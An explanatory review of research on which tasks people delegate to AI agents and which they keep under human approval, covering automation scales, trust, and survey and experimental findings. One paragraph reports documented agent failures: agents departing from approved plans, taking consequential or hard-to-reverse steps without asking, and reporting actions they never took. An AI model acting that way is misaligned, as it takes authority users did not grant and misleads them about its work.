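# Which tasks people delegate to AI and which they keep under human approval

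## What it means to delegate a task and keep approval over it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as sending messages, running code, filling in forms or making payments. People delegate a task to an agent when they have it carry out the task, rather than asking it for advice and acting themselves. People rarely treat delegation as all or nothing, and many are willing to let an agent do the work as long as a person approves or rejects an action before it takes effect. This decision is usually called human approval or sign-off.

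The share of interactions in which users delegated a task to AI rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August, according to an analysis by the AI developer Anthropic. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of what goes wrong when people hand work to agents, cites the analysis.

For example, a traveller whose airline has moved her flight might ask an AI agent to rebook her so that she doesn't miss her grandmother's birthday lunch. The agent would have to search for other flights, choose one, pay the fare difference and write to the family with her new arrival time.

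### Advice, delegation and the decision

If she had asked a chatbot which flights would still get her there, she would have received advice. A wrong answer would do no harm until she acted on it, and she might notice a wrong date while buying the ticket herself. When the agent buys the ticket, she loses that chance unless someone adds a step for her to check it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, treat advice and delegation as different acts for this reason. They point out that most research on trust in machines has studied people who take advice but still make the decision themselves. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) counts any use of an agent that can act on external systems as delegation.

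*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a task into parts. Whoever delegates also transfers authority to act, and has to settle who is responsible and who answers for the outcome. Mittal and colleagues add that delegation involves discretion, since nobody specifies a task completely. A traveller who tells an agent "Get me there before Saturday lunch" leaves open which airport to use, how long a layover to accept, whether to give up a seat she has paid for, and how much more to spend. The agent fills such gaps when it plans, acts and reports back, and it can complete the request in a way she would never have agreed to.

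People can delegate the work of a task and keep the decision. An AI agent can do all the searching and typing for a purchase and leave the user to decide whether to buy. A driver who follows a navigation app turn by turn does the reverse, still driving but leaving most decisions about the route to the app, although its directions are formally only advice.

### What approval, interruption and review can still prevent

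Approval comes before an action, so in principle it can prevent any harm the action would do. In practice it protects only against problems the person can see in the request, which dep 	end partly on whether she is approving a plan or a particular action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an assistant that allowed both: users first edited the agent's step-by-step plan, then took part as the agent carried out each step. The 248 participants worked on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by card, in a simulated environment and with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. According to the summary in *Delegating or Doing?*, the agents were useful when the plan was good and users stayed involved, but trust suffered when a plan was only superficially plausible. Such plans are hard to judge at the approval stage. For example, "Book an earlier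 flight, pay, notify family" looks fine but doesn't show that the earlier flight lands at an airport three hours from the lunch the user needs to reach.

An agent may also depart from the plan or act without asking. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from Reddit communities about AI and found 6,623 reports of agents behaving in ways their users did not expect. In 11.5% of these reports, the agent departed from the expected course, for example from a plan the user had approved. In 4.2% it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have gone ahead. These reports show that such failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people choose what to complain about online. The ranking of failures on Reddit did not correlate with what 73 experienced users said they had encountered.

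These are reasons to ask for approval directly before the consequential action and to show the details, such as the exact flight, price and card. But this leads to more requests, and people become less attentive when they have to approve many actions in a row, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Interruption is the power to stop an agent while it works. It can prevent only the steps the agent has not yet taken, which may be fewer than they seem. If a traveller stops the agent after it has cancelled her old ticket but before it has bought the new one, she has no ticket. She also has to be watching and have time to act, and a card payment leaves her little time. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists devices that leave a person no time to intervene, including airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers.

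People may not step in even when they have plenty of time. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew could have intervened at any point but did not, and the ship ran aground. Some experimental evidence suggests that handing over the execution of a task makes a person worse at taking it back. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran simulations of a complex control task at different levels of automation, with occasional failures. Automating the execution of a chosen option helped them most while everything worked, but when the automation failed, those it had taken out of the execution recovered less well. The task was very different from travel booking,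 but a traveller who has not looked at flights all day is in a similar position when she suddenly has to take over a half-finished rebooking.

Review happens after the action, when the person can only repair the damage or keep it from happening again. How much she can repair depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call reversibility. It is easy to undo a draft email or a flag on a database entry, but hard to undo sending the email or deleting the database. The traveller can return a refundable ticket, and she can correct a message to her family, though by then they may have moved the lunch. Review can work well where good records exist. Shneiderman notes that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage from "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms have lost billions of dollars within minutes.

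Review also depends on how easily someone can check the result, which Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability. A person can compare the departure time and price with the airline's confirmation in a minute, but has to repeat the search to find out whether the agent picked the best available flight. The agent's own report is weak evidence for either, since in 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent reported actions it had never taken. The 73 users who rated descriptions of failures for their study also judged the more severe kinds harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the finding is tentative, but it is a reason not to leave the most harmful actions to review.

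### Why one scale of automation is too coarse

Engineers asked how much to delegate to machines long before AI agents existed. Their best-known answer is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level one the computer gives no help. At levels two to four it lists the options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level seven it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the person.

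The ladder usefully separates approval, veto and notice after the fact, which sit on neighbouring rungs but differ a great deal in what they protect. However, it gives each task only one rung. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For the flight, an agent might gather and compare fares by itself, suggest one, and pay only after the traveller agrees.

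Shneiderman's objection is that the ladder assumes more automation always means less human control, an assumption still present in the six levels engineers use to classify self-driving cars. He plots automation and human control on separate axes instead. Surgical robots score high on both, because they let a surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could. An airbag has high automation and no human control, while playing the piano involves high human control and no automation. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the ladder's levels more seriously than expected.

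Researchers who study ordinary people's wishes have often used shorter ladders. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, offered four degrees of delegation:

- The person does the task without AI.
- The person leads, and the AI helps or makes recommendations when appropriate.
- The AI leads, and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation when appropriate.
- The AI does everything once it has the task, with no human involvement.

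This question is easy to answer and useful for comparing many tasks. But a traveller who picks her own flight and then lets the agent pay once she confirms fits both of the middle answers. The wording combines leading a task with doing most of it, and giving suggestions with giving permission.

Wheeler and colleagues divide delegation into four dimensions. *Execution* is how much of the task the AI performs. *Collaboration* is how much the person stays involved along the way. *Leadership* is how far the AI directs the activity. *Authority* is whether consequential actions remain subject to a person's approval, review or override. These dimensions can vary separately. In their survey of US adults, wanting collaboration was not associated with wanting less automation once the analysis controlled for other factors. Authority is the least well measured of the four, because the survey had rating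 questions only for the other three, and authority emerged from respondents' written answers. One respondent wanted an agent to coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement bounded autonomy, in which the AI carries out large parts of a task and the person keeps authority at the points that matter.

Here is how the traveller might divide up her rebooking along those lines.

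| Step | Execution | Collaboration | Leadership | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Agent | None | Agent, within her deadline | Agent; she can look through the results later |
| Choice | Agent draws up a shortlist | Close: she asks about layovers and airports | Traveller | Traveller chooses |
| Payment | Agent enters the card details | One look at the total | Agent | Traveller approves before the charge |
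| Message to the family | Traveller writes it; agent supplies the arrival time | Close | Traveller | Traveller sends it |

A single level for the whole task would fall somewhere in the middle and describe none of these rows. Payment best shows why execution and authority need separate columns, because the agent does practically all the work and still cannot spend anything without her. The message is the opposite case, and she may keep it simply because she wants her grandmother to hear from her, not because of the risk of a mistake. For a routine business trip, the same woman might hand over all four steps, set a price limit in advance and read the receipt that evening. She would then have approved a rule instead of a purchase, and would depend on review to catch anything the rule didn't cover.

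### Trust and reliance

Most explanations of where people draw these lines are based on trust. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where "agent" can mean a person or a machine. Vulnerability is important to this definition. If the new ticket were free and the traveller could undo every step, she would have little at stake and so little need for trust.

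Lee and See distinguish three bases on which trust in automation can rest:

- *Performance* is what the system does: how reliable, predictable and able it has proved. The traveller might recall that it booked her last two trips correctly.
- *Process* is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation. She might know that it compares total prices, with baggage, across all the airlines on the route.
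- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether she is using it as they intended. She might wonder whether the company behind it earns a commission on certain flights.

The three bases of trust call for different evidence. A long run of correct bookings is evidence of an agent's performance, but it doesn't show whether a commission influences the agent's choices. Lubars and Tan turned the three bases into survey statements about the AI's ability, the need to understand its reasons, and whether it would protect the respondent's interests. Lee and See suggest, based on research about trust between people, that trust is fairly stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. If that carries over to machines, a traveller who knows only that an agent has always worked may stop using it after one bad booking.

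Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See place them in a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't. Operators may trust an automated system but leave it off because they have no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. People may also rely on a system they distrust. Stuck in a queue with a nearly empty phone battery, the traveller may let an agent she distrusts rebook her flight because she would otherwise miss the lunch. If she taps "approve" without reading, she has relied completely on the agent's choice, whatever she would tell an interviewer about wanting control.

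Lee and See argue that a person's trust should match what the system can do, which they call calibration. More trust or reliance is therefore not good in itself. Trusting a system beyond its abilities invites misuse, as with the crew of the Royal Majesty. Too little trust leads to disuse, as in Lee and See's example of paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automation by rejecting automated controllers.

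Calibration is difficult for someone who trusts or distrusts a system as a whole. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. A traveller with high specificity may trust an agent to find flights, distrust it with her card, and have no opinion yet about its messages. Wheeler and colleagues open with a similar imagined user, who approves a cheaper flight with a tap but hesitates when the same agent offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication schedule. Trust can also be specific to a time. An agent that handles ordinary schedule changes well may be a poor choice during a snowstorm, when its seat data are out of date within minutes, and a well-calibrated traveller would want approval back for that afternoon. Lee and See cite research showing that people's general trust in others is not reliably related to their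 trust in a particular person. If the same is true of machines, whether someone says she trusts AI is a poor guide to whether she would let it pay for a flight.

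## How willingness to delegate is measured, and what the surveys find

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) found that American workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks they rated. In October 2026, half of the Australian adults in another survey said they would not let an AI agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). One person could easily have given both answers, because the workers rated how much they wanted an AI to do a task for them, while the Australians said whether an agent could act without their approval.

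### A hundred tasks and four degrees of control

In 2019, before chatbots were in common use, Lubars and Tan made an early attempt to compare many tasks using a single question. They gathered 389 tasks from AI conference papers, job descriptions, news coverage and daily life, and cut them down to a varied 100, from brushing one's teeth to deciding whether to launch airstrikes. Each participant saw one task and, at the end of the survey, answered "what level of AI/machine assistance would you prefer?" by choosing among the four degrees of delegation described earlier, from doing it without AI to leaving it entirely to the AI. In the "personal" version of the survey, participants imagined doing the task themselves. In the "expert" version, they imagined asking someone else to do it, which let Lubars and Tan include work such as diagnosing cancer. The 992 usable answers came from Americans on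 Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and amount to about five per task in each version.

Before choosing, participants rated statements about the task, which Lubars and Tan had grouped into four factors:

- *Motivation*: whether the task is enjoyable or meaningful, whether the person wants to master it, and how valuable it is to her. Only the personal version included this factor.
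- *Difficulty*: how much social skill, creativity, effort and training the task takes, and how confident the participant is that a person can do it.
- *Risk*: whether someone has to answer for mistakes, how unpredictable the circumstances are, and how much harm a failure would do.
- *Trust*: the three statements described earlier, based on performance, process and purpose.

In both versions, most people wanted a person to stay involved, and the most common answer was that the person should lead and the AI assist. Few chose full automation. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI only), none of the 100 tasks reached an average of 3.5, the threshold Lubars and Tan set for a preference for full automation.

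Trust in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with delegation, at 0.52 in the personal version and 0.59 in the expert version, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The belief that the AI would protect the participant's interests came next, at 0.48 and 0.52. People wanted to delegate less when they thought a task needed social skills or creativity, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.30. After Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they had run, no statement about risk, motivation or the need to understand the AI's reasons had a clear correlation with delegation.

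People's answers about trust and their preferred degree of delegation may partly express a single attitude, because each person gave both answers within a few minutes and with the same imaginary AI in mind. Even a correlation of 0.59 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in people's preferences unexplained.

Risk may still matter despite its weak result. In the expert version, diagnosing flu averaged 2.4 and diagnosing cancer 2.0, while explaining a cancer diagnosis and the treatment options to a patient averaged only 1.4. Participants thought mistakes about cancer would do more harm, but they also thought the cancer tasks took more expertise and trusted the AI less with them. These averages can't separate the effect of risk from those of expertise and trust. The effect of motivation is easier to see in two tasks from the personal version. Reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged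 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting 3.0, although participants rated the stories as less risky. They also found reading the stories themselves far more rewarding.

Participants agreed little about which tasks to delegate. Lubars and Tan measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer for each task and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.063 in the personal version and 0.174 in the expert version. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most contentious tasks. Each task also had only five answers, so one or two people could noticeably change its average. Hiring a new employee averaged 1.8 in the personal version and 2.2 in the expert version, and the difference would have disappeared if two of the five people had moved by one step.

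The levels of willingness found in this survey are now mainly of historical interest. Its instructions described an AI agent as "a computer, machine, robot, or some other form of automation", and nobody answering in 2019 had used anything like a current agent. Later researchers still ask the same question about many concrete tasks.

### Workers and the tasks of their own jobs

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how much they wanted AI to do tasks from their jobs. The 844 tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and were limited to those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Each worker rated only tasks from their own occupation that they confirmed they knew. The workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview. Before rating a task, they considered how much they enjoyed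 it and whether they feared for their job. They then supposed that an AI system "can do this task for you completely" and answered "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

The 46.1% is a share of tasks, not of workers. It counts every task whose average rating was above 3, the point labelled "moderately", including those only just above it. Averages near either end of the scale were rare, with 7.1% of tasks at 4 or more and 6.2% at 2 or less. The most common reason workers gave for a rating of 3 or higher was that automation would free their time for more valuable work (69.4% of such answers). They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might lead to them losing their job, though both correlations were modest, at −0.28 and −0.22. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

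A second question was about human involvement. Shao and colleagues used it to place each task on what they call the Human Agency Scale:

- H1: the AI agent does the task alone.
- H2: the agent does best with a little human input.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent can finish the task only with human input.
- H5: the agent depends on a person's continuous involvement.

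H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2%. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the university's AI institute, reports 45.2% as the share of respondents who wanted an equal partnership. The share of occupations and the share of respondents are different measures, because many people in an occupation where H3 was most common may have chosen another level.

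Fifty-two AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks on both scales, to compare these wishes with what the technology could do. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary for 47.5%, and a lower one for about a quarter. Financial examiners, for example, most often chose H4, while the experts mostly rated their tasks H1. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, most often chose H3 where the experts thought H5 necessary.

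Workers had to say how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is partly a factual question about AI, but Shao and colleagues treat the answers as the level of involvement workers want. Someone who wants to hand off her expense reports may still choose H4 because she expects the agent to get them wrong. Some of the gap between workers and experts could therefore come from disagreement about what AI can do, and the gap may be a poor measure of how much control workers would insist on if they shared the experts' view.

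The first question, about how much workers wanted a task automated, gives a cleaner comparison. Shao and colleagues combined the answers with the experts' ratings of AI capability to sort the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire for automation | AI capability in early 2025 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | High | High | 43.1% |
| Red light | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
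| Low priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

For nearly a third of the tasks, experts thought AI could do the work but workers did not much want it to. The two zones with high desire add up to 55.8%, more than the headline 46.1%, so some tasks with an average of 3 or less must have been placed in them. The capability column is also out of date, because agents have improved a great deal since early 2025. If workers' wishes have stayed the same, tasks will have moved from the bottom two zones to the top two.

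Shao and colleagues also matched the tasks to start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator, and found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the red-light and low-priority zones. They see this as a mismatch between investment and what workers want. However, those zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks, so the matches are spread about as they would be if founders had not considered workers' wishes.

As in 2019, people differed more than tasks did. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in the ratings. Each task had only roughly seven ratings, so by a rough calculation, nearly three-quarters of the differences between task averages could come from which workers happened to rate which task. The ranking of individual tasks therefore deserves little weight. Tax preparers' scheduling of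 appointments with clients ranked highest, with the maximum score of 5.00. Tracing lost baggage, for airline and travel clerks, and contacting potential vendors, for logistics analysts, ranked lowest, at 1.50. The overall shares are more reliable. The four zones hardly changed in size when Shao and colleagues kept only 238 tasks on which workers agreed relatively well and had clearer preferences.

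### Everyday life and what predicts delegation

Wheeler and colleagues also asked about following up on a lost bag, but from the passenger's side. It was one of 45 uses of AI in their survey, which ran between April and July 2026. Each of the 289 respondents rated nine uses, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question closely resembled the one Shao and colleagues used. Respondents imagined an AI system that "could do this task for you completely" and answered "how much of the task would you want it to do?" on a scale from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

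Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Learning averaged 2.26, household management 2.09 and personal finance 2.07. Workplace tasks, physical health and creative work were all close to 1.95, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. Respondents sometimes differed sharply. In personal finance, 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount". Across all areas, 16.0% were "none" and 15.0% were "the entire amount".

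Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how strongly each of several attitudes was associated with wanting more automation, holding constant the other attitudes, the area of life and the respondent's background. The last column of the table below multiplies each estimate by the length of the attitude scale to show the predicted difference between people at opposite ends of it.

| Predictor | Change in preferred automation per step (scale 0 to 4) | From lowest to highest answer |
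|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent for this task | +0.47 | +1.9 |
| Wanting the AI to lead in a human-AI team | +0.20 | +0.8 |
| Having used AI for this task before (yes or no) | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.08 | −0.3 |
| Concern about privacy | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Trust is by far the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. The predicted difference between someone who doesn't trust the agent at all and someone who trusts it completely is about twice the gap between travel and mental health. As with Lubars and Tan, though, part of this may be because the questions about trust and delegation capture the same attitude. The same caution applies to wanting the AI to lead, which is close to willingness to delegate in other words. Loss of fulfilment and expected savings are more clearly separate from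 willingness to delegate, and they have much smaller effects.

Respondents were most concerned about privacy in mental health and personal finance. This concern may well lower their trust in an agent, which would explain why privacy added little to a model that already included trust. Their general attitude to AI also made no detectable difference once the model included their trust in the agent for the particular task, which fits Lee and See's idea of functional specificity.

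Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described, in their own words, how the AI should do the task. In 66.2% of these answers they wanted it to help, suggest or explain, and in 48.0% they wanted it to carry out the task or produce the result. A quarter contained both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept approval, choice or a final say for the person. This is surprisingly low, given that large majorities in the polls below refuse to let AI act without oversight. The question did not mention approval, so some people may have taken it for granted and others may care about it only when asked, but we can't distinguish these cases from the answers.

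All the respondents had used AI before, and 54% used chatbots or similar tools at least daily, so the averages are probably higher than they would be for a typical group of Americans.

### Polls about AI that acts without review

National polls reach a broader group, and several have asked about AI acting alone. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens whether they would let AI do various things "without any human review or oversight". The largest share, 65%, said they would definitely not allow AI to fly a passenger plane they were on. The next highest shares were for driving them and their family on the highway and for choosing military targets and firing weapons (57% each), followed by representing them in a legal dispute and deciding whether they got a job they had applied for (55% each).

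Even the most acceptable tasks had only minority support. About 28% would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase for them, and the same share would let it handle and reply to their calls and messages. A quarter would let it decide whether they got a mortgage or loan.

Willingness differed much more between users and non-users than among these tasks. The table gives the share who would definitely or probably allow each one.

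| Task without human review | Use AI at least daily | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the price of a major purchase | 52% | 8% |
| Choose the news or information they see | 47% | 4% |
| Assign their daily tasks at work and set their schedule (workers) | 69% | 14% |
| Evaluate their job performance (workers) | 59% | 8% |
| Monitor their child's phone and messages and report problems (parents) | 71% | 17% |

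The figures show how much a survey's result depends on who answers it. A survey of regular users can find majority support for something that the country as a whole rejects. The figures do not show that using AI makes people more willing to delegate, since people who were already willing are more likely to become daily users.

YouGov's list also mixes questions about tasks people delegate to AI themselves, such as negotiating a purchase, with questions about decisions affecting them that others delegate to AI, such as a bank's decision on their loan. A person's answer about the loan may reflect what they think of the bank, or of their chances with a human loan officer.

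In March 2026, CBS News asked 2,500 US adults a looser question, about what they would be comfortable having AI do. Its *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that people tended to accept impersonal or boring tasks such as proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Comfort is hard to interpret because someone who imagines AI filling in a tax return may or may not also imagine checking it before it is filed.

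Laguilles describes a survey in which the market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australians in October 2026 which of ten tasks they would let a personal AI agent do without checking with them first. The most common choice was adding items to a shopping list (25%), followed by negotiating a lower bill (19%), and managing a calendar and reserving a table at a restaurant (17% each). Only 8% would let an agent book flights or holidays, and 7% would let it make a purchase. Half of the Australians would allow none of the ten tasks, compared with 40% of the 1,385 Americans who answered the same questions.

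People in both polls are surprisingly willing to delegate negotiation, given how much money can be at stake. They may assume they could still reject a price the agent agreed to, but this is a guess.

The result for flights contrasts most sharply with that of Wheeler and colleagues, whose respondents wanted more automation in travel than in any other area. Differences between the samples probably explain some of this, since Wheeler and colleagues recruited only people who had used AI. Their question also let people imagine an agent that does all the searching and booking but asks before it pays, while Conjointly's question ruled this out. The difference between the countries is too small to explain the contrast.

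### Choices with money at stake

Respondents had nothing at stake in these answers. Wheeler and colleagues tried to measure how much people valued automation by asking what they would pay for an automated version of each task. The median answer for a one-off service was $10, and the highest was an unrealistic $200,000. The median was $5 for travel, the area people most wanted to automate, and $15 for workplace tasks, where they wanted less automation. People who wanted more automation were more likely to offer to pay something, but among those who offered, wanting more automation was not clearly associated with larger amounts.

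Economists usually prefer to observe choices that affect people's pay. In a typical experiment on delegation, participants do a task such as forecasting and are paid according to their accuracy. They can rely on their own judgement or hand the decision to an algorithm or another person. Participants who keep the decision when the alternative is more accurate on average can expect to earn less.

It is hard to tell why someone declines to delegate a decision. She may value being in charge, but she may also overrate her own skill or dislike the particular risk that delegating involves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to isolate the first of these reasons. Their two-stage experiment did not involve AI.

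In the first stage, one participant could keep the right to decide on a project or delegate it to another. Whoever held the right also chose how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. The first participant chose how much effort she would make if she kept control, and stated the minimum effort the other participant would have to make for her to delegate. At that threshold, keeping control and delegating should be equally attractive to her, and each is a lottery with known chances and payoffs.

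In the second stage, participants put a money value on the same lotteries, this time with no decision rights attached. If being in charge has no value of its own, someone should value her two lotteries equally, because she was indifferent between them in the first stage. If she values the delegation lottery more, the difference is what she was giving up to stay in control:

*price of control = value of the delegation lottery − value of the control lottery*

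If she values the delegation lottery at $12 and the control lottery at $10, being in charge must have been worth $2 to her, because she treated the two as equal in the first stage. Her attitude to risk affects both valuations in the same way, and because the chances are written out, there is little room for overconfidence. A large majority of participants valued decision rights for their own sake.

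Later experiments measured the price of delegating to an algorithm more directly. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) gave participants a menu of choices between their own assessment and an algorithm's, and varied how much money they would gain or lose by ceding control. A simple menu might pay participants $10 if they rely on their own answer and it is correct, and between $7 and $13 if they rely on the algorithm's and it is correct. A person who thinks the two are equally accurate and cares only about money would switch to the algorithm as soon as it paid more than $10. Someone who also thinks they are equally accurate but doesn't switch until the algorithm pays $12 wants an extra $2 to give up the decision.

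Some participants also learned how well the algorithm performed. This made them more willing to rely on it, even when ceding control cost them more than trusting their own assessment, but they still used it less than would have been best for them. Not knowing the algorithm's accuracy therefore explained only part of their reluctance. The rest could come from valuing control itself or from believing they would beat the algorithm this time, and a menu rules out the second explanation less well than the lotteries do.

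People may also be reluctant to give up a decision for reasons unrelated to machines. It would be misleading to call someone averse to algorithms if she would refuse to let either an AI or an equally good human recruiter choose a new employee. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf use two more paid experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, to examine how much of people's apparent distrust of algorithms comes from discomfort with giving up authority at all. Survey questions that mention only AI, such as those of YouGov and Conjointly, can't distinguish that discomfort from distrust of algorithms. Wheeler and colleagues asked about both humans and AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' trust in a human worker to do the task for them averaged 3.41, against 3.02 for an AI agent. So people had reservations about handing tasks to anyone, and somewhat more about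 handing them to AI.

Paid choices are better evidence than opinions about what people will do, but they come from small, artificial tasks. Losing $2 in a laboratory is very different from missing a family lunch because an agent booked the wrong flight. Experiments that only let people keep a decision or hand it over also leave out the arrangement many of them want, in which the AI does the work and a person approves the result.

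### One task under every instrument

The table below uses the example of a tax preparer who wants an agent to read her clients' emails, suggest appointment times and write the replies, but who wants to approve each appointment before the agent confirms it. Her wishes are the same in every row. The last column gives the closest published result, which sometimes concerns a slightly different task.

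| Instrument | Her answer | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Lubars and Tan: four degrees of delegation | The AI leads and asks for confirmation (3 out of 4) | Average of 3.0 for scheduling an important business meeting |
| Shao and colleagues: desire for automation | "A lot" (4 out of 5) | Average of 5.00 for tax preparers scheduling client appointments |
| Shao and colleagues: Human Agency Scale | Limited collaboration (H2) | H3 is the most common level in 45.2% of occupations |
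| Wheeler and colleagues: how much of the task | "A lot" (3 on the scale from 0 to 4) | Average of 2.37 for communication, which includes scheduling appointments |
| Wheeler and colleagues: written answers | The agent does the work, and she approves it | 76.8% of answers on scheduling appointments wanted the AI to carry out the task |
| YouGov: without human review or oversight | No | 28% would let AI handle their calls and messages |
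| Conjointly, reported by Laguilles: without checking first | No | 17% of Australians would let an agent manage their calendar |
| Paid choice between keeping and ceding the decision | She keeps it until the payment for ceding is high enough | No comparable figure for scheduling |

She would count as a supporter of automation in the first five rows and as someone who refuses it in the two polls. A journalist could use her answers to write that workers are eager to hand their calendars to AI, or that they refuse to. The paid experiment would measure how much she values making the decision, but it would not show that she is happy to delegate everything else.

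The published figures also differ in what they count, and only the polls report a share of all adults. The 3.0 from Lubars and Tan is an average of about five people's answers, and the 5.00 comes from a handful of tax preparers. The 76.8% leaves out everyone who wanted no AI involvement, because Wheeler and colleagues did not ask them how AI should do the task.

Answers about hiring are harder to compare because the surveys differ in the respondent's position as well as in wording. When Lubars and Tan's participants imagined choosing a new employee themselves, their average answer was 1.8, close to the option in which the person leads with some help from AI. YouGov's poll asked people to respond as applicants, and 55% would definitely not let AI make the decision without human review. A manager could, without contradiction, welcome an AI that sorts applications for her and object when another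 company's AI rejects her own.

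## Objections that fade as AI improves and objections that remain

A job applicant may object to an AI deciding whether to hire her because she expects it to judge her badly, for instance by misreading a gap in her CV. This is a performance objection, which would disappear if AI did the task well enough. She may instead have a principle objection, believing that a person should make the decision however accurate the AI is. Many people probably hold both kinds of objection.

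A job applicant may object to AI screening because she fears mistakes or because she thinks a person should decide. In the first case, a recruiter's approval is a safeguard, and she could do without it once the AI made fewer mistakes than recruiters do. But if she thinks a person should decide, her objection remains when a recruiter approves the AI's list without reading it, even if every choice on the list is right.

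People with either objection answer "no" when a survey asks about today's AI. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking again, this time supposing that AI does the task better and more cheaply than people. If the answer changes to "yes", the objection was about performance. If it stays "no", the objection has another basis, though not always a principle in the ordinary sense. Someone who opposes automated call centres because the staff would lose their jobs has no reason to change her mind when the AI becomes better and cheaper, since employers would then be more tempted to replace people. Hers is a principle objection by the definition above, but she might drop it if the staff were generously compensated.

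### 940 occupations, each rated twice

In *Performance or Principle*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Friis and Riley (2025) applied this test to 940 occupations. They surveyed 2,357 US adults, with quotas to match the census. Each person rated ten occupations chosen at random, which gave 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

*Drawing the Line* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a seminar presentation on ethical limits to AI use, describes the procedure. Participants read an occupation's official title and description, then said whether, "given current capabilities", AI should assist workers with the job's core tasks and whether it should fully automate those tasks. They then imagined that AI had advanced until it could outperform humans at those tasks at a much lower cost, and answered again.

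Full automation had majority support in 30.0% of occupations with current AI and 58.3% with the imagined AI. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports nearly universal support for AI as an assistant, at 94–96%.

The rise from 30% to 58% shows that many refusals depend on what people think AI can do. It tells us less about how many people changed their minds, because the percentages are shares of occupations in which most raters supported automation. If 11 of an occupation's 25 raters supported automation at first, two more would make a majority. If many occupations started just below half, a modest shift in opinion could have given hundreds of them a majority.

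The second question also changed two things at once, so someone who came to accept automated tax advice may have done so because of the price. Because the same people answered both questions in a row, some may also have felt they should change their answer for the new scenario. Giving each scenario to a separate group would show how much this mattered.

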